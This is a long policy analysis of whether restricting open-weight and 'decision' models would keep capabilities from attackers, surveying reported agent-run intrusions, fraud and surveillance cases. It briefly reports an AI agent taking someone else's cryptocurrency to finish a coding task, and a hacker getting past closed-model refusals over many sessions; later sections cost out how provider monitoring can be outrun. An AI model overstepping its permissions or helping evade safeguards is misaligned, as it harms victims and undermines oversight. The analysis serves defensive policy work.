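An attacker with a local copy of a model needs no key. The attacker can run the model on a rented server that the malware contacts. Defenders can still find and block the server's address, but no AI company is monitoring the requests. The attacker could also put the model on the victim's computer. This would be impractical with the model behind PROMPTSTEAL, which takes up about 64 gigabytes, but Laya takes up less than one. Downloading Laya would still be conspicuous, but some computers could run it without a noticeable slowdown. Malware that carries its own decision model is conjecture. It would also have to contain its questions and permitted answers, so a search like SentinelOne's might still find it.

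### Intrusions run by agents

The malware described so far gets a piece of code from a model and then follows a fixed sequence of steps. An agent also chooses what to do next, which leaves fewer decisions to the attacker.

In an early case, made public in August 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Particle News' *Anthropic details AI driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards on Claude* reports at least 17 victims, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demands of about $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude decided which data to take and analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Here a closed chat model judged what stolen data was worth, one of the jobs that earlier seemed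 suited to a decision model. But Claude also harvested passwords, broke into networks and wrote the ransom notes, which a decision model couldn't do.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company had detected in mid-September. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated. Free agent software had helped the method spread, since anyone could download much of what the Chinese group had built.

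Anthropic's September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. All the intrusions below used Claude, a closed model, and had victims.

| Attackers | What the agents did | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Ran phishing, and rebuilt malware when security software detected it | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Tested stolen credentials, broke in and copied data | Over a terabyte from one company; data on about 200 customer organisations of another |
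| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Looked for software flaws and gathered documents around the clock | Students' personal data; citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency |
| A lone French-speaking activist | Scouted targets, reviewed code and checked results | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly linked to European politics |

AI's involvement in these cases is well established, because Anthropic could see the requests. Some of the harm is less certain. For example, the ShinyHunters affiliates said they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

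Anthropic observes that people were still heavily involved in selecting targets, turning the results into money and reviewing what the agents found. In several of the worst cases, a person directed every step. This is some evidence against the idea that attackers are eager to let models choose their victims. However, a fraudster with a million names needs some kind of automation to choose among them, even though a hacker with 42 targets has little reason to use it.

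### An attacker who scored software flaws

One hacking case from 2026 included a job much like a decision model's. On 30 July, researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 published findings on a Chinese-speaking hacker, apparently working alone, whose agent attacked computers with little supervision. IANS Research's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports 460 targets, mostly in China and neighbouring countries. According to Unit 42, the hacker mainly used the open-weight model DeepSeek with a free program called Hermes Agent. The agent looked for weaknesses, downloaded published attack code and tried it.

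Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes a separate part of the operation that identified flaws worth attacking. A program collected reports of new software flaws, used DeepSeek to score how exploitable each one was, and sent alerts to the hacker by Telegram. A decision model could do the scoring, but the saving would be trivial. Scoring 1,000 reports of 500 tokens each would cost about two cents a day with Jev, compared with $5 a day, plus a little for output, with a chat model priced at $10 per million input tokens.

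The case gives some support to both sides of the argument over open weights. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* notes that the hacker had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex but attacked with neither. OpenAI's safeguards refused some requests, and the company eventually disabled a linked account. An open-weight model therefore made up for the limits on a closed one. But the scoring depended on a hosted service, DeepSeek's API, that accepted the requests, so the hacker didn't need to download the weights for it.

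Forkast reports that many of the attempts on the 460 targets failed because they worked only on systems configured in a particular way. Another attack that month also seems to have failed. Aviatrix, a network security company, says an agent running on DeepSeek spent five days probing Jesta Security, an Israeli firm, as part of an attempt to take over more than 1,200 machines. Jesta intercepted it. Both companies sell protection against such attacks.

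### Black October

Security experts gave the name "Black October" to a run of incidents in autumn 2026. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) shows that the label covers attacks in which hackers used AI, plain human errors, and cases in which an AI company's own agent did something unauthorised. In one case, which involved no attacker, an OpenAI agent took cryptocurrency from somebody else's wallet to finish a coding task, though the currency was on a test network and worth very little.

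With the help of AI models, researchers found a pair of flaws, known as php2shell, in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The US cybersecurity agency CISA at first said it had seen nobody exploit them. Five days later it confirmed that attackers were doing so and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems. CISA's notice does not show how many attacks succeeded or whether the attackers used AI.

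*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign with much firmer evidence of both AI use and harm. Over several weeks from 25 September, one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites. They breached about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The hacker used both open and closed models, through DeepSeek and Claude Code, and the tokens cost about $5,000.

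That is about $4 per attempt and $50 per breach, excluding the hacker's time and other expenses. At those prices, the hacker could afford to attack every site on the list. If the attempts all cost about the same, a decision model that perfectly predicted which ones would succeed would have saved about $4,600. Decision models matter more when each attempt is expensive or success is much rarer than one in twelve.

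In another October attack, intruders got into some accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding service. The company said the breach affected 1.4% of its users, and some reportedly lost as much as $1,700. The harm is well supported, but the main evidence for the AI's role is the founder's statement that an autonomous model had been attacking the company "non-stop" for 48 hours.

Incident counts are harder to interpret. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) gives figures from a Reuters survey of 16 security companies:

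| Company | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Emergency requests from regular clients up fivefold |
| Sygnia | Attacks up threefold on a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents more than double the 2026 monthly average |
| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but severe breaches steady |
| Sophos and Huntress | No overall change on a year earlier |

Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. When one of its clients tried to pay a ransom, the criminals said they were too busy and asked it to wait. Parts of the industry were clearly under great strain, but the survey doesn't establish how many of the incidents involved AI. News of the PHP flaws may also have prompted nervous companies to investigate things they would usually ignore. Counts were flat at Sophos and Huntress, so the surge apparently didn't reach everyone,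 perhaps because those firms have different kinds of customers.

### Sorting the victims of fraud

Fraudsters already sort their targets, often by simple rules. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a "pig butchering" network, which won people's trust over time before taking their money. It often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their golf posts. The scammers used ChatGPT to write engaging messages in natural English. They could have found the golf posts without AI, but a model that read each profile might have chosen better targets.

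OpenAI's other fraud cases also involve writing and impersonation. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) lists scammers who posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to an operation in Poipet, Cambodia. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* connects that operation to romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls.

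The largest fraud in Anthropic's September report was a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a Chinese studio. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep talking. Some users confided that they were seriously ill or in acute distress, and the model usually stayed in character.

The studio had little need to choose its victims, because lonely people came to it by downloading an app. It used a small model from another company to rate the attractiveness of faces, check photos and voices, and suggest replies for the real people it hired to make video calls. Its software also tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot. This is good evidence that fraudsters will divide their work among models when it suits them and give the narrow tasks to a small one. A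 decision model could take over the ratings and photo checks, and perhaps also identify the users who have become suspicious.

Criminals also sort people whose data they have stolen. Anthropic (2025) reported that somebody used Claude to analyse logs from password-stealing malware and profile the victims. The ShinyHunters affiliates graded stolen credentials by resale value. They found many of these credentials by downloading 1.8 million Android apps and scanning them for hidden keys, which ordinary software could do because keys have recognisable formats. A model would be more useful for sorting material with no fixed format, such as a million stolen emails, to find those that could embarrass the senders.

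Rapid7's *The Anatomy of a Crypto Fraud Pipeline* describes another operation, which the security firm discovered through a web directory the criminals had left open. The directory contained lists of phone numbers, fake login pages and scripts for dialling targets. The operator had relied on AI coding assistants to build the operation. Rapid7's summary links AI to writing the software, not to deciding whom to call, although a fraudster would want to sort a long list of phone numbers.

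### Sorting citizens

The surveillance cases most closely resemble a decision model's work. In the cases below, all from Anthropic's September report, operators gave Claude posts, messages or articles and got back labels, scores or lists of people.

| Operator | What went in | What Claude returned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surveillance vendor active in the Persian Gulf | Batches of about 25 social media posts | Each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with confidence ratings | Anthropic closed the account during a pilot |
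| A suspected Chinese contractor targeting Uyghurs in Syria | Chat from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels | Profiles of people under financial or family strain, with scores for how approachable they were | The operator tried to recruit people as informants |
| A Chinese police academy student | Material on local unrest | Ten private citizens, sorted by type of "control", such as coercive questioning | Unknown |
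| A suspected contractor for the Chinese government | 15 to 30 or more news articles a day | Scores for political sensitivity, and written briefings | Some briefings recommended action by the state |
| An Iranian security unit | 155,216 tweets | 39 opposition and diaspora accounts | The unit chose the accounts for monitoring |

The vendor's requests look almost exactly like requests written for Jev. The vendor had defined six groups in advance (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural) and asked for a confidence rating with each answer. A calibrated decision model might well have suited the vendor better.

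Similarly, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that accounts linked to Chinese government entities had tried to use ChatGPT to analyse large sets of social media data, according to IT Brew (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that some users asked for help designing monitoring tools and profiling dissidents. The design requests show what users hoped to do, but not that anyone built or used the tools.

There is less evidence of censorship. None of the operations in the table had Claude decide which messages to block. The closest examples are efforts to get other people to remove material. An Iranian unit used Claude to build a bot that sends mass complaints to Telegram, and the contractor who targeted Uyghurs planned a similar campaign against exiled journalists. Those cases show that governments and their contractors want to silence people, and the scoring of news articles shows that they trust a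 model to rate political sensitivity. Filtering a whole country's messages with a decision model is still a predicted use rather than an observed one.

Price wasn't much of an obstacle in these operations. At a generous 500 tokens per tweet, running all of the Iranian unit's tweets through Jev would cost $3.26. At the prices Almeida gives for language models, the input would cost between $16 and $776, which a security agency can also afford.

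Anthropic also describes a surveillance platform built for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Reading one 500-token message per card per day would cost $525 a day with Jev, while language models would cost between $2,500 and $125,000 a day for input alone. The most expensive model would cost about $46 million a year, which could well deter a poor country. The cheapest would cost under $1 million a year, so here too cheap chat models had already removed most of the financial barrier.

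### Choosing compared with writing

Attackers seem to use models mainly to write malware and other attack tools. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This was the most common use, found in 67.3% of the accounts. The same accounts could also have used Claude to choose targets, so the figure doesn't show that choosing targets was rare.

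When a model did make choices, it usually also did work that a decision model can't. The agent that selected data to steal had also broken into the network. The contractor who looked for Uyghur informants also used Claude to draft messages to them in Syrian Arabic and translate their replies. Using a cheaper model just to make the choices would have changed little in either case.

The separate scoring jobs are better evidence for the worry about decision models. The flaw scores, the vendor's demographic labels and the dating apps' photo ratings are all narrow judgements that attackers or their suppliers built into larger programs. Those attackers and suppliers would have an obvious reason to try a decision model if it were cheaper or more accurate. But none of these cases describes an attacker who gave up because judgements cost too much. That cost may have stopped other people from starting,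 but reports about banned accounts can't show whether it did.

### What providers can't see

AI companies are well placed to study misuse because they can read requests that never become public. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) calls this a "unique vantage point". But they see only what happens on their own services, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Anthropic saw a Chinese military researcher run a private model alongside Claude, and it learned about the dating studio's smaller model only because the studio also used Claude.

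Misuse that involves only local models tends to be discovered by accident. Palo Alto Networks' researchers got an unusually complete picture of the lone hacker because the agent had mistakenly put its files on the open internet. Rapid7 found its fraud operation through a similar mistake. Careful criminals who keep everything on private machines are much less likely to be reported, so a count of published cases will overstate how popular closed models are with attackers.

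The reports probably also undercount cases where attackers used models to make choices. A harmful request for a judgement is harder to spot than a request for malware, and even if a provider notices a fraudster's scoring requests, it may not publish the case. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel examples, so it would be unlikely to include a criminal who used a model to rank a list of names. SiliconANGLE reports OpenAI's finding that people used its models to spot scams three times as often as to create them, but this comparison has similar gaps because OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises.

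Anthropic's cases end in August 2026, before Jev's launch, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, is about Russian and Iranian propaganda. Neither is likely to reveal a fraudster who adopted a decision model in September.

Mali's platform shows that a provider may be able to do little even when it finds misuse. A consultant used Claude to write the platform's software, including a component that produces an intelligence file on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped the design work, but the finished platform runs on local models in Mali and kept operating.

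## Would restricting these models keep the capability from attackers?

A rule against releasing weights could fail in the same way as Anthropic's ban on the consultant in Mali, but on a larger scale. The rule protects people only if attackers who can't download one model can't find or make an adequate substitute. For decision models, they almost certainly can. The case for restriction is stronger for the most capable hacking models, because attackers seem to get those later.

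### Reading a choice out of a chat model

SemIf's developers didn't train anything. They took Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight chat model, and found a way to read its answer before it writes one. Their program labels the permitted answers A, B, C and so on, and asks for a letter. The model reads the request once and gives a score to every token that could come next, as it would before writing any reply. The program keeps only the scores for the permitted letters and turns them into probabilities:

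pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the score for option k, and T is the temperature, which is 1 by default. A higher T makes the probabilities less extreme.

According to Witteveen, SemIf's readings matched the model's written answers on 18 of 21 choices. With so few questions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 64% to 97%. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) provides better evidence. Li and Wagle used numbers instead of letters with the same unmodified model, and it chose correctly on 188 of the 231 public questions (81.4%) in JevBench, a benchmark for decision models. The model scored the same when it wrote its answers out, so reading the choice directly did not reduce accuracy. SemIf scored 80.5%.

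In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found that Jev scored 86.6% on those questions. They also tested larger open-weight models, both unmodified and after fine-tuning on about 260,000 example decisions. Their main score, out of 100, combines accuracy and calibration on 2,352 questions they assembled. They checked accuracy separately on seven public datasets.

| Model | Main score, unmodified | Main score, fine-tuned | Public datasets, unmodified | Public datasets, fine-tuned |
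|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.6 | 89.0 | 88.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0 | 86.8 | 88.3% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 75.4 | 85.0 | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.6 | 79.3 | 76.8% | 85.0% |

Jev scored 80.1 on the main test and 88.0% on the public datasets. The evidence that open models can match Jev is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can beat it. Geuter and colleagues used their own test to choose some training settings, and the large gains on that test mostly disappear on the public datasets, except for the smallest model. Jev also leads by about three percentage points on tests of general knowledge. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that Jev was the most accurate of the models compared on two of 13 benchmarks, which covered general knowledge and science, but did much worse in mathematics.

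An attacker who wants more accuracy than Jev offers can let the open model reason before it chooses. Li and Wagle allowed Qwen3.5-4B up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning per question, and its JevBench accuracy rose from 81.4% to 94.8%. Reasoning sacrifices the speed that makes decision models attractive, so it would suit the few doubtful cases better than a whole list.

Most of this ability comes from the general training a chat model has already had. Geuter and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Gemma 4 31B that had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. It scored only 70.3, well below the ordinary chat version without fine-tuning. To stop people from making decision models, a government would therefore have to stop the release of ordinary chat models.

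### How much one old chip can do

At its reported 33 to 40 milliseconds per question on a single, ageing Nvidia T4, Laya can get through a lot of text:

- 86,400 seconds in a day ÷ 0.040 seconds = 2.16 million questions
- 86,400 seconds in a day ÷ 0.033 seconds = 2.62 million questions

Jev would charge between $45 and $55 for that many questions of 500 tokens each. Mukkunnoth (2026), who founded the company that makes Laya, gives a shorter time in *I Built Non-Autoregressive Decision Models with RL a Year Ago*: 7.2 milliseconds per question when Laya handles questions in batches, which would come to 12 million a day. Laya can also run without a graphics chip. Unsloth, which makes software for running models locally, runs it by default on a computer's ordinary processor with 4 or 5 gigabytes of memory, though more slowly.

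Accurate answers are harder to get. Laya needs fine-tuning to do much better than chance, and Mukkunnoth reports 76.6% accuracy for a version tuned on work such as invoices, customer service and security alerts. At that accuracy, a T4 running all day would produce more than half a million wrong answers.

Some of those answers would come with high confidence. Mukkunnoth tested the English version of Laya in 51 languages, with 20 options per question. In Khmer it got all 100 questions wrong, with an average confidence of 95%. The company offers a multilingual version, but a user who picked the wrong version could not tell from the probabilities.

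Mukkunnoth also describes an earlier model that is more relevant to fraud. In March 2025, 18 months before Jev's launch, he published the weights of a model that reads a sales conversation and estimates after each turn how likely it is to end in a purchase. A fraudster deciding which replies to pursue faces a similar question. A rule prompted by Jev would have come too late to keep this earlier model private. However, the model was trained on sales of business software, so it might be poor at predicting who will fall for a fraud, and there is no known case of its misuse.

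### What a rule on decision models would miss

A government rule restricting the release of models that return choices and write no text would cover Laya but not Qwen3.5-4B, which is a chat model. Yet a program can use Qwen3.5-4B's weights as a decision model. Li and Wagle estimate that a 4-billion-parameter model costs only $0.046 per million tokens to run, about a tenth more than Jev's price. They also note that more than 60 community-made decision models had already appeared on JevBench's leaderboard.

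A broader rule could cover every open language model above a certain size. To include Qwen3.5-4B, the limit would have to be low enough to cover models that run on a laptop. A limit that low would burden a huge number of harmless projects, and it would not affect copies that people already have.

A narrow rule might still make some attackers' work harder, because a finished product saves them steps such as calibration. Gemma 4 31B is badly overconfident until somebody corrects it. For yes/no questions, Geuter and colleagues had to set the temperature to 7.2, which lowers a probability of 99% to about 65%. Finding the right value takes a set of questions with known answers, which a maker like TypeSafe has already collected.

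This correction matters less for the fraudster in the earlier invented example. Changing T moves all the probabilities for a yes/no question towards 50% without changing their order, so a fraudster who ranks a million names and starts at the top would contact the same people in the same order. The fraudster would still need good probabilities, or a record of past results, to know when to stop.

Inexperienced users can also make a model worse by fine-tuning it. When Li and Wagle trained Qwen3.5-4B only on sorting customers' requests, it answered "yes" too often, and its JevBench accuracy fell from 81.4% to 74.9%. A fraudster using such a model would waste approaches on unsuitable targets. Li and Wagle fixed most of the problem by adding reasoning exercises and longer texts to the training data, and a method that changes fewer of the weights raised accuracy to 84.0%. An attacker could follow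 their published recipe or download a model that someone else has already tuned.

Based on the earlier figures, if a restriction forced the fraudster to use a model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly instead of 97%, the number of victims would fall from 678 to 567 and the profit from $266,000 to $203,000. Sparing 111 people is worthwhile, but the fraud would still be very profitable. The benefit would also last only until someone published a better open model, which might not take long because Geuter and colleagues have released their models, code and training data.

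All of this describes the decision models of late 2026. Geuter and colleagues say their results don't rule out that special designs or reinforcement learning could do better than their simple method. If a company built a model far better than any open substitute at judging people, keeping its weights private could matter much more.

### How far open models trail in hacking

A weekend project can match a decision model, but nobody builds leading hacking models that way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the makers of open models take four to seven months to catch up with them, as noted earlier. The range comes from two kinds of test.

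One test consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, ranging in difficulty from novice to expert. The other uses simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. The main network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps.

| Open model | On short tasks | On The Last Ones |
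|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 5 months earlier | Behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out 7 months earlier and wasn't a leading model for hacking |

Multi-step attacks resemble real break-ins more closely than short tasks do, so the wider gap there is good news for defenders. But AISI considers the gap weaker evidence because it tested fewer simulated networks than short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, and AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. If it lost track, better agent software might fix the problem without a new model. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, which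 probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. However, the simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the results may overstate how well the models would do against defended networks.

The lag has shortened. AISI measured 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives 4 to 8 months for AI abilities in general, based on other organisations' data, and also finds that the lag has shortened over two years.

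If closed models improve suddenly, open ones can be only a few months behind and still be much less dangerous. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its results for GLM-5.2 couldn't be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in the joint UK and US tests described earlier. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 did better still, and was about four months behind by the US government's estimate. Open models therefore seem to have followed even a large jump after a few months.

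### What the open models cost to run

AISI also compared costs, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than its rival, while GLM-5.2 was only 2.5 times cheaper. These figures use the makers' advertised prices, and someone running the weights on rented machines could pay more or less. The comparison also includes only tasks that both models always solved, which leaves out the hardest work, where a closed model might succeed at once while an open one fails repeatedly.

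A difference of $12 hardly matters to someone attacking one valuable target, but it matters more to someone who attacks thousands and expects most attempts to fail. A hundred thousand attempts would cost $1.25 million at Opus 4.5's price per task and $28,000 at DeepSeek V4-Pro's. Restricting open weights could therefore make mass attacks more expensive, even if it didn't prevent them, provided no other cheap model could do the same work.

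### What a delay is worth

AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders. How much it helps depends on how quickly they work. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every h months, the share still open after a lag of L months is:

share still open = 2^(−L / h)

| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
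| 2 months | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% | 56% |

The repair speeds are invented, but they show which organisations benefit from a delay. If the lag shrinks from ten months to four, an organisation in the middle row has eight times as many unrepaired flaws when attackers catch up. A slow organisation, perhaps a small hospital with old equipment, is exposed either way, and a technician who could install the updates would help it more than another three months of delay.

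The calculation assumes that defenders can use the closed model from the day it comes out, but most couldn't with Mythos Preview. If an organisation has to wait two months for access, a four-month lag leaves it two months to prepare, and at the middle row's speed, half of its flaws will still be unfixed by the end. New software also brings new flaws, so defenders will still have flaws to fix after any delay.

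Delay helps less with decision models, because defenders have no comparable flaws to repair. Banks could use the time to improve their fraud checks, but otherwise a six-month delay prevents only the harm the model would have done in those six months.

### The access order of June 2026

The White House order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June 2026 is a rough test of what happens when a government restricts access to leading models. That month, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which AISI judged the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time of its tests.

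The order had no power over Z.ai, and GLM-5.2 gave people everywhere a capable model that the US government couldn't switch off. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's February model on short tasks, but scored zero on the harder exploitation benchmark, where Mythos Preview had some success. An attacker who needed the abilities of Mythos probably couldn't get them from any open model that month, though GLM-5.2 may well have been enough for ordinary break-ins.

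The order also took the models away from defenders, including foreign ones who could have used the time to find flaws in their own software. If attackers wait four months for an open equivalent and defenders lose access for part of that time, the restriction shortens the head start it was supposed to give defenders.

This is weak evidence about attackers' behaviour because the outage lasted less than three weeks and no one has published a count of attacks that stopped, continued or moved to another model. The timing is also not evidence that the order caused Z.ai to release GLM-5.2, because training such a model takes far longer than a few weeks.

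Uren, writing that same month, called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". His main example is a hacker with little skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Both models are closed, so a ban on open weights wouldn't have affected him. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker eventually got all the help he wanted. Uren argues that hacking and legitimate security work look the same unless the provider knows who is asking and why.

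The example is a better argument against complacency about closed models than against restriction in general. Providers of closed models could check customers' identities more strictly or watch for patterns across sessions, which they can't do with a downloaded model. But as long as closed services let such people through, restricting open weights will withhold less of the capability from attackers than the measured lag suggests.

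### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could use the harmless sales test suggested earlier for Clef to compare Jev with an unmodified open model and a fine-tuned one. The test would need several thousand non-buyers to measure the false-positive rate reliably. Researchers could also give the open model to programmers with no background in machine learning and record how long they took to match Jev. If they matched it in an afternoon, restricting decision models would achieve almost nothing. If most failed after several weeks, a restriction could at least keep less skilled fraudsters out.

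For hacking models, the most useful evidence would be a record of what attackers do after they lose access. AI companies know when they ban an account, and firms that investigate break-ins sometimes recover attackers' files. Together they could work out how many banned attackers opened a new account, switched to an open model or gave up. They could also measure what share of serious flaws defenders had fixed by the time an open model could exploit them. If that share were high, even a four-month delay would be worth having.

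## Which safeguards work on a model that only chooses?

Keeping a decision model's weights private protects people only if the company that runs the model can recognise harmful use and stop it. Chat models do part of this themselves, since they may decline a request to write a fake letter from a bank, but a decision model can't decline a request because it can only return numbers.

None of the answer fields that TypeSafe AI lists for Jev allows a refusal. Many decision models are built on chat models whose makers trained them to refuse some requests, but a decision model can't refuse when it must pick from a list of answers that doesn't include a refusal.

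The service around the model can still reject a request. hev mind's developer blog post *OpenAI makes four* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's Decisions API, then in public beta, as a tool for ranking search results, in which the API "refused some choice questions outright". The test used public collections of questions about science, nutrition and finance, so the refusals don't show that the service can recognise harmful use.

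A maker could also train a model to give useless answers on forbidden subjects, such as 50% for every yes/no question. Honest users who asked about those subjects would also get useless answers instead of calibrated ones, and they might not notice.

### The makers' rules

OpenAI's decision service runs on the language model GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). The company's general rules, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect in their current form on 20 November. They state that OpenAI monitors use and that people who break the rules may lose access. Customers can also reach the service through Microsoft, whose guide, *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026), describes the same three kinds of answer.

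TypeSafe AI's *Terms of use* (2026) applies to visitors to the company's website and forbids them from using the site for any illegal purpose. It also forbids using the site to develop new products without written permission, yet TypeSafe wants developers to build new products with Jev. The terms are therefore a poor guide to what a paying customer may ask the model.

Anthropic's rules for Claude are more detailed. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) covers customers who buy access through cloud providers and authorised resellers, as well as the people who use those customers' products. A safeguards team looks for violations and can warn customers, slow their access or end it. The policy governs how people use the models, so it doesn't exclude any industry outright.

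A company that controls access can also change its rules as it learns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the new policy draws on misuse the company saw over the previous year in propaganda, weapons development and surveillance. The policy now puts the rules on fake accounts and hidden sponsors in one section. The maker of an open-weight model can write a stricter licence for its next release, but people who already have a copy under a licence like Apache 2.0 can keep using it under the old terms.

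### What one request reveals

All these rules are about the user's purpose, which a request to a decision model rarely shows. Suppose a debt charity receives 5,000 letters a week and wants to answer the most desperate people first. It asks the model about each letter, "Does this writer sound worried about money?" A fraudster selling fake loans could ask the same question about the same letter and get the same probability.

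Chat models have a related weakness. In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism put harmful requests to 27 language models. The models helped with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was to cause harm and 42% when it was research, although the technical content was the same. Refusal in chat models evidently depends a good deal on the stated purpose, which people who use a decision model don't have to give.

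Blunter questions don't reveal much more about a customer's intent. A scammer might ask "Would this person fall for an investment scam?", but so might a bank deciding which customers to warn. A pollster and a secret police force could both ask about a writer's political leaning. A set of questions reveals more than a single one, and OpenAI's service accepts up to 400 questions per request, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). If a customer asks whether each person is lonely, has savings and trusts strangers, the provider has some reason to look closer, though the customer could still be a charity that protects old people from fraud.

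### What an account's history adds

The provider can learn more by combining clues, but honest customers outnumber criminals so heavily that weak clues are almost worthless. In an invented example, a service has 100,000 accounts, and fraudsters hold ten of them. Two fraudsters and about 10,000 honest customers ask about money worries. A search for suspicious patterns across each account's requests flags nine fraudsters and about 1,000 honest customers. Of those flagged, six fraudsters and about six honest customers share payment details with an account that the service has already banned.

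| What the service looks for | Fraudulent accounts | Honest accounts | Chance that a flagged account is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about money worries | 2 | 9,999 | 0.02% |
| A suspicious pattern of requests | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| The pattern and a payment link | 6 | 6 | 50% |

If it used only the pattern, the service would have to investigate more than 1,000 customers to find nine of the ten fraudsters. Adding the payment link reduces the list to 12, which one employee could check in a day or two, but this would miss four of the fraudsters. A patient criminal with clean payment details would be among those missed.

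The service also has to act quickly. In the earlier fraud with a million names, replacement accounts at $50 each eliminated the profit only if the service closed every account within about 145 requests. Botmonster Tech gives Jev's rate limit as 1,200 requests a minute, so a fraudster could send 145 in about seven seconds, likely before any pattern is clear.

The provider has more time to act when targets are rarer. The best sorter considered earlier, which ranks 99% of pairs correctly, earns the fraudster $113,000 from the list of 100 million names. If each account costs $50, the provider could let each one send about 44,000 requests and still eliminate that profit. An account sending at the full rate would reach that number in 37 minutes. The rate limit is also a modest safeguard, because a single account that sent one name per request would need 58 days to get through the list. Monitoring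 accounts is therefore most effective against the schemes that depend most on cheap decisions.

Low prices leave little money for monitoring. TypeSafe earns about $21 from sorting a million names at 500 tokens each, which wouldn't pay for an hour of a skilled investigator's time. Having a larger model review every request, at one cent each, would cost almost 500 times as much as the requests themselves. Reviewing one request in 10,000 would add only about 5% to the bill and might show what a large customer is doing, since large customers usually repeat the same few questions. But it would probably include none of the first 145 requests and only four or five of the first 44,000. Counting requests and comparing payment details would cost much less, so those checks would probably have to come first.

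### Resellers

Many of Jev's customers reach it through resellers and never deal with TypeSafe. Netlify's *TypeSafe Jev 1.14.0 Now Available in AI Gateway* says that developers who build on Netlify, a web hosting company, can call Jev with no API keys. As a result, TypeSafe may not know who these developers are.

| Evidence | What it can show | What the maker may lose when a reseller stands in between |
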